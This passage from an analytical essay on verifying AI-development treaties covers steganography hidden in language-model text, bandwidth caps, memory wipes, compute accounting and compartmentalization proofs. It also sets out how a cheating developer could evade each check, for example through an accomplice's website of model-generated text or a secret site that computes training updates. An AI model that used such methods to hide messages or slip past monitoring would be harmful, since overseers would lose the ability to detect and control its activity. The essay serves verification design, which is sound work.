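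Later work ruled out the first of these hopes in some cases. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin proved that a sender can hide data at a steady rate without changing the traffic's statistics at all. Their proof assumes that the symbols in ordinary traffic are independent and follow the same distribution, which is not true of language.

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) extended perfect hiding to any distribution the sender knows exactly, including the output of a language model. Suppose a model would choose its next word at random, with a probability of 1/2 for "cheap" and 1/4 each for "low" and "good". To hide one bit of an encrypted message, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the sender writes "cheap" for a 0 and tosses a coin between "low" and "good" for a 1. Each word appears exactly as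 often as it would without a message, but the receiver can read the bit.

A rule of this kind is called a coupling, because it links the two distributions while leaving each unchanged. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that hiding is perfectly secure if and only if it uses a coupling. The amount of hidden information is

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S)

where X is the encrypted message and S is the text that the sender publishes. The coupling does not affect the first two terms, so the sender hides the most by making the joint entropy H(X, S) as small as possible. In the example, the message has 1 bit of entropy and the word has 1.5. The joint entropy is also 1.5, because the word determines the bit, so the word carries 1 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1 bit.

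They tested an approximate version of the method on the language model GPT-2, an audio model and an image model. The difference between ordinary and altered output was about as small as the computer's rounding errors, while three earlier methods left differences many orders of magnitude larger. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) points out that the receiver sometimes decodes bits wrongly, and that the method takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large.

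The theorem assumes that the sender and receiver share a secret key, that the sender knows the exact distribution of ordinary traffic, and that the warden only watches. A sender could not use it to defeat exact replay, because only one word at each step would match the recorded seed and the verifier would notice any other.

The theorem does apply to content fetched from the web. The verifier does not know the seed, if any, behind an outside page. Nobody knows the exact distribution of holiday photographs, so a message hidden in one might still be detectable. But the owner of a website that openly publishes text written by a language model knows the exact distribution of that text. If the owner is the prover's accomplice, no statistical test on the text could reveal a message hidden in it. The verifier would have to paraphrase the text, block it, or limit how much of it arrives.

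### How much leakage matters

These results show that some leakage may be unavoidable, but they don't establish a minimum rate. Arms control has long relied on verification that falls short of certainty. The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on verifying the 1979 treaty that limited Soviet and American nuclear weapons, describes verification as adequate if it would reveal a secret deployment large enough to matter strategically, even if the United States could not detect every minor departure from the treaty.

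How much hidden data an agreement could let leak depends on how much a secret project needs to move. If a secret contains S bits and must stay inside for a time T, the channel's rate has to stay below S/T. The table applies this limit to several kinds of secret.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 kbit/s | Rate at which it would take a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an experiment worked | 1 bit | 1 millisecond | 1 bit a year |
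| An encryption key | 256 bits | 0.26 seconds | 1 bit every 34 hours |
| A one-page description of an algorithm | 3 kB | 24 seconds | 1 bit every 22 minutes |
| A short program | 100 kB | 13 minutes | 1 bit every 39 seconds |
| A low-rank update to a model | 4 GB | about a year | 1 kbit/s |
| A full set of weights | 1 TB | about 250 years | 254 kbit/s |

If leakage were limited to 1 kbit/s, stealing a large model would take far longer than the model would stay worth stealing. No design described so far comes close to protecting a key, because someone could leak one in about six hours just by faking chip failures.

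Small secrets need other kinds of protection. An operator can change keys often, so that a leaked one soon stops working, or store them in hardware that uses a key without revealing it. Neither method protects an algorithmic idea, but an employee can also memorize an idea and leak it, so a slow channel adds less risk than it seems to.

The two parties also worry about different leaks. Stolen weights or ideas mainly harm the prover, while the verifier fears that the prover will get the results of forbidden work out of a monitored site. How much leakage a treaty can tolerate therefore depends on the size of the smallest forbidden result that would matter. A ban on training large models can tolerate several kilobits a second, because training moves a great deal of data, but a ban on using an approved model to answer one dangerous question can tolerate almost no leakage, since the answer may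 fit on a page.

### Deterring a cheater who must stay hidden

A verifier may not need to block a channel if using it is risky enough. States that join an agreement and then cheat usually want to keep the benefits of membership, so they have to stay hidden. Cryptographers call such an opponent a covert adversary. Let G be what the prover gains by cheating successfully, L what it loses if caught, and d the chance of detection. Cheating does not pay if

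d > G / (G + L)

If the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from cheating undetected, a 10% chance of detection is enough to cancel the expected gain. The chance of detection also grows with time. If a secret project runs an independent 5% risk of detection each month, the risk reaches 46% after a year and 71% after two. A project that has to evade network taps, inspections, power measurements and whistleblowers every day would struggle to stay hidden, even if each of these can miss something.

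This argument works best against long projects, such as training a model, and poorly against one-time leaks. An encryption key, for example, has already leaked by the time anyone finds the queries that carried it.

Replay will always accept a page from an accomplice's website, so it contributes nothing to d, even if the prover repeats the trick for two years. Any risk of being caught has to come from other checks, such as an investigation of who owns the site. Prompt injection and changing web pages also give the prover excuses, which reduce L because other states may not be sure that the prover cheated.

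The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, published *The Verification Issue* late in the Cold War. It argues that arms control did not deter Soviet violations, and that many of them mattered militarily. Its main examples are a new missile, the SS-25, and a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. Americans knew about both and still disagreed about how to respond. The think tank was arguing against the arms control policy of the time, but its objection also applies here, because if detection has no consequences, L is zero and no chance of detection is high enough.

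### Bandwidth limits

A verifier that cannot judge what a message means can still limit how much data moves, how long it is stored and how much computing goes unexplained. Most such measures are meant to stop secret training on chips the prover has declared for inference.

They rely on the fact that training and inference use a network differently. When many machines train one model, each calculates corrections to the weights, called gradients, from its own share of the data. The machines must then combine their gradients, which are about as large as the model. During inference, separate copies of a model don't need to exchange anything, and each mainly receives and sends text.

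In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the traffic between two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. In one comparison, training sent about 1 GB per second between the machines and inference about 10 kB, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. They propose limiting this traffic to 1 MB per second. Generating text and short videos stayed well below that limit. Generating images came closest, with peaks of about 700 kB per second.

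They also tried to get under the limit with DiLoCo, a training method that lets each machine work alone for many steps before the machines combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still caused bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, which the monitor detected. A hard cap would have slowed this run but not prevented it, since 100 GB can pass through a 1 MB/s link in about 28 hours. But the model had only 8 billion parameters. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, a single exchange of 1.3 TB would take over two weeks at that speed.

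The prototype is not secure. Its monitoring software runs on the prover's own machines, so the prover could report false figures. The software also took readings only every 15 seconds and did not cover every connection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend better hardware and attempts to break the system before anyone relies on it.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design that divides the chips into small groups, called pods, limits each pod's traffic, and sends every request to a randomly chosen pod. The prover then cannot easily arrange for particular pods to work together on training. The design does not read or recompute any traffic.

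Heavy tool use makes these limits harder to meet. If a rack of about 100 chips serves 1,000 agents, and each agent fetches a 1 MB page every ten seconds, the rack receives 100 MB per second, a hundred times the proposed limit. If a separate server first converts each page to 3 kB of plain text, the rack receives only 300 kB per second, which is below the limit. This solution doesn't work for agents that need screenshots. At 500 kB per screenshot, 1,000 agents each receiving one screenshot every ten seconds need 50 MB per second.

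Random routing also works less well for agents than for chatbots. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and if each step goes to a different pod, the new pod has to receive and reprocess the whole context.

### Three thresholds for slowing training

Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is inference. Clymer (2026), in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, argues that this could defeat a bandwidth limit on its own, because a developer could produce attempts on its declared chips and calculate the updates at a secret site. Clymer assumes that the secret site has 5% of the developer's computing power, because intelligence agencies have historically misjudged hidden military assets by a median of about 15%.

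The scheme requires some hidden traffic, because the updated model has to reach the declared chips and the best attempts have to get out to the secret site. Clymer concludes that, to interrupt it, verification must be strict enough for at least one of three measures to reach a certain threshold.

| Measure | Threshold | Reason | Could governments do it with a year's preparation? |
|---|---|---|---|
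| Recomputing outputs | Hidden data below 0.01% of traffic | Only one attempt in 10,000 could get out | Probably, but perhaps not below 1% |
| Wiping memory | Every few minutes | A 3 GB part of a model takes about 8 hours to arrive at 100 kB per second | Perhaps impractical |
| Accounting for computation or memory | Over 95% explained | The unexplained rest is no larger than the secret site | Probably, but nobody had demonstrated a robust version |

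The 0.01% threshold comes from research in which reinforcement learning already worked less well when training used only one attempt in 16. Keeping only one in 10,000 is far more extreme than anything Clymer found in published work. At 1%, the developer would lose little, because the secret site could process only the best 5% of attempts anyway.

Clymer thought that meeting any one of these thresholds would delay training by at least a year, but knew of no prototype that met one. In a note added to the post later, after more thought and conversations, Clymer considered it feasible to develop the measures at short notice and expected prototypes of some within months. Clymer thought recomputing outputs and accounting for memory were the most likely to work. The post is based on about a week's research, so the thresholds are best read as rough targets.

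Rinberg and colleagues limited leakage to 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, which is still up to 50 times too high. The exact replay described earlier gives reason for hope, because it would leave no room for hidden data in the replies that are checked.

Search queries could push the share of hidden data in outgoing traffic back above the 0.01% threshold. If 20 of the 344 bits a query can carry are hidden data, as in the earlier estimates, the share within queries is 5.8%. Queries would then have to make up less than 0.2% of all outgoing traffic to keep the overall share below the threshold. A chatbot that rarely searches could meet this condition, but a research agent probably could not.

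The thresholds also do not cover the declared model's own transcripts. The prover may keep these openly and use them to train another model elsewhere, without a hidden channel.

### Memory wipes

A secret model can arrive only slowly through a narrow connection, so a verifier can try to erase it before it is complete. It is hard to prove that the prover has erased everything. In the method Clymer describes, the chips fill their memory with random-looking data generated from an agreed seed. The verifier then requests randomly chosen pieces of the data from randomly chosen chips. Generating the data takes time, so a chip can respond quickly only if it has stored the data, which leaves no room for anything else. Afterwards, the prover reloads the approved model through a separate fast connection.

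The wipe has to be almost complete because even a small unwiped portion of memory could hold a model. A rack of 100 chips with 192 GB of memory each has 19,200 GB in total, and a 1 GB model would fit in 0.005% of that. In an early test, the engineering company Amodo Design reportedly took about 24 hours to wipe a rack and left more than 100 TB unwiped. Removing the storage drives from the rack would shorten a wipe to tens of minutes, which is still much longer than Clymer's threshold.

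Agents take longer to restore after a wipe than chatbots do, because their contexts are longer. At two bytes per token, 1,000 chatbot conversations of 2,000 tokens each total 4 MB, which takes 40 seconds to reload over a 100 kB/s connection. For 1,000 agents with contexts of 100,000 tokens each, the total is 200 MB, which takes 33 minutes. The prover would barely have restored the agents' work before the next wipe. A faster connection for saved contexts would solve this, but the contexts contain pages from outside, so any data hidden in those pages would survive the wipe.

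Tool use also speeds up the secret model's arrival. If the rack receives 100 MB of web pages per second and 1% of that is hidden data, a 3 GB part of a model arrives in 50 minutes instead of 8 hours. Wipes every few minutes would still interrupt the transfer. If an accomplice supplies the pages, so that all of their content can carry hidden data, the transfer takes 30 seconds, and no practical wipe schedule would be frequent enough. If the rack received only plain text, at 3 kB per page and again with 1% hidden, the transfer would take more than 11 days.

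### Accounting for computing power

Compute accounting compares declared work with the machines' capacity, and it does not depend on where an agent's inputs came from. Reading a page with hidden data takes as much computing as reading any other page, so an accomplice's website gives the prover no direct advantage.

Explaining 95% of the computation is nevertheless hard when most of the workload comes from agents. Serving software normally saves the intermediate results for the part of an agent's context that has not changed since the last step. If the context contains 50,000 tokens and a step adds 500, the chips process only the 500 new tokens when the earlier results are saved, but all 50,500 when they are not, which is about 100 times as many. If a verifier assumes the chips processed all 50,500 when they processed only 500, the prover has plenty of unaccounted computing capacity for a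 secret project. The verifier therefore has to know which results the software saved and when it deleted them.

Waiting causes a similar uncertainty. While an agent waits for a slow website, the chips can serve other users, but if there are too few requests, some chips stand idle. A record of declared work looks the same whether those chips were idle or doing secret work.

Accounting for memory could help, because a chip that holds an approved model and the saved results of many agents has little space left for another model. But paused agents make the space harder to check, because the prover can move their saved results to other storage and bring them back later. The verifier would also need to record those moves.

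### Proofs of compartmentalization

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes verifying the structure of the work instead of its content. Work is compartmentalized if it consists of separate small tasks that each start from the same frozen model and have limited input data, computing and output. Ordinary inference has this form because one user's answer does not depend on another's. Large-scale training does not, because each step builds on the weights that the previous step produced.

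A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 MB, while training on a trillion tokens requires a million times as much input. Splitting the training into small steps does not bring the input down to the size of a prompt, because each step then needs the current weights and other saved values, which for a very large model amount to 10 or 20 TB. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks while training a frontier model, even with algorithms designed to deceive the verifier. The checks would not require the developer to reveal confidential information or stop serving customers.

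The margin shrinks when agents use tools, but much of it remains. A task with 100 screenshots brings in 50 MB, 25 times as much as the million-token prompt. An hour of online video brings in 2.25 GB. A limit high enough for the video would still be almost 9,000 times too low for 20 TB of training data and saved values. But that limit would be more than half the size of a 4 GB low-rank update, so the method protects much better against training a new frontier model than against adjusting an existing one.

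The verifier also has to decide what counts as one task. If an agent's entire run is one task, the limit on computing must be high enough for hundreds of steps. If each step is a task, the limit can be low, but the context has to be sent in again at every step. An outside website can link tasks that are supposed to be separate, since one agent can post a result there and another can read it. The size limits still apply to each task, so short findings could pass between tasks this way more easily than gigabytes of weights.

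### Better training algorithms

All these measures depend on training needing much more communication than inference. Clymer sees no fundamental reason why training must. Google researchers have reduced how often machines exchange results by a factor of about 2,000 with little loss of performance, and other methods shrink each exchange by a factor of about 100. If the two savings multiplied, which nobody has shown for a frontier model, they would exceed the 100,000-fold difference that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured.

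Developers might also divide a model into thousands of parts, each small enough to send over a low-bandwidth connection between two wipes. Clymer knows of no system that performs well when divided into 5 MB parts, but has no strong argument that it is impossible. If AI systems can invent new training methods quickly, a limit that works at the start of an agreement may fail soon afterwards.

Instead of training a large model in secret, a developer might only need to train a small model on each rack every few hours to find out which algorithms work best. No data would have to cross between racks during training, and the result sent out at the end of each experiment could be only a few bytes.
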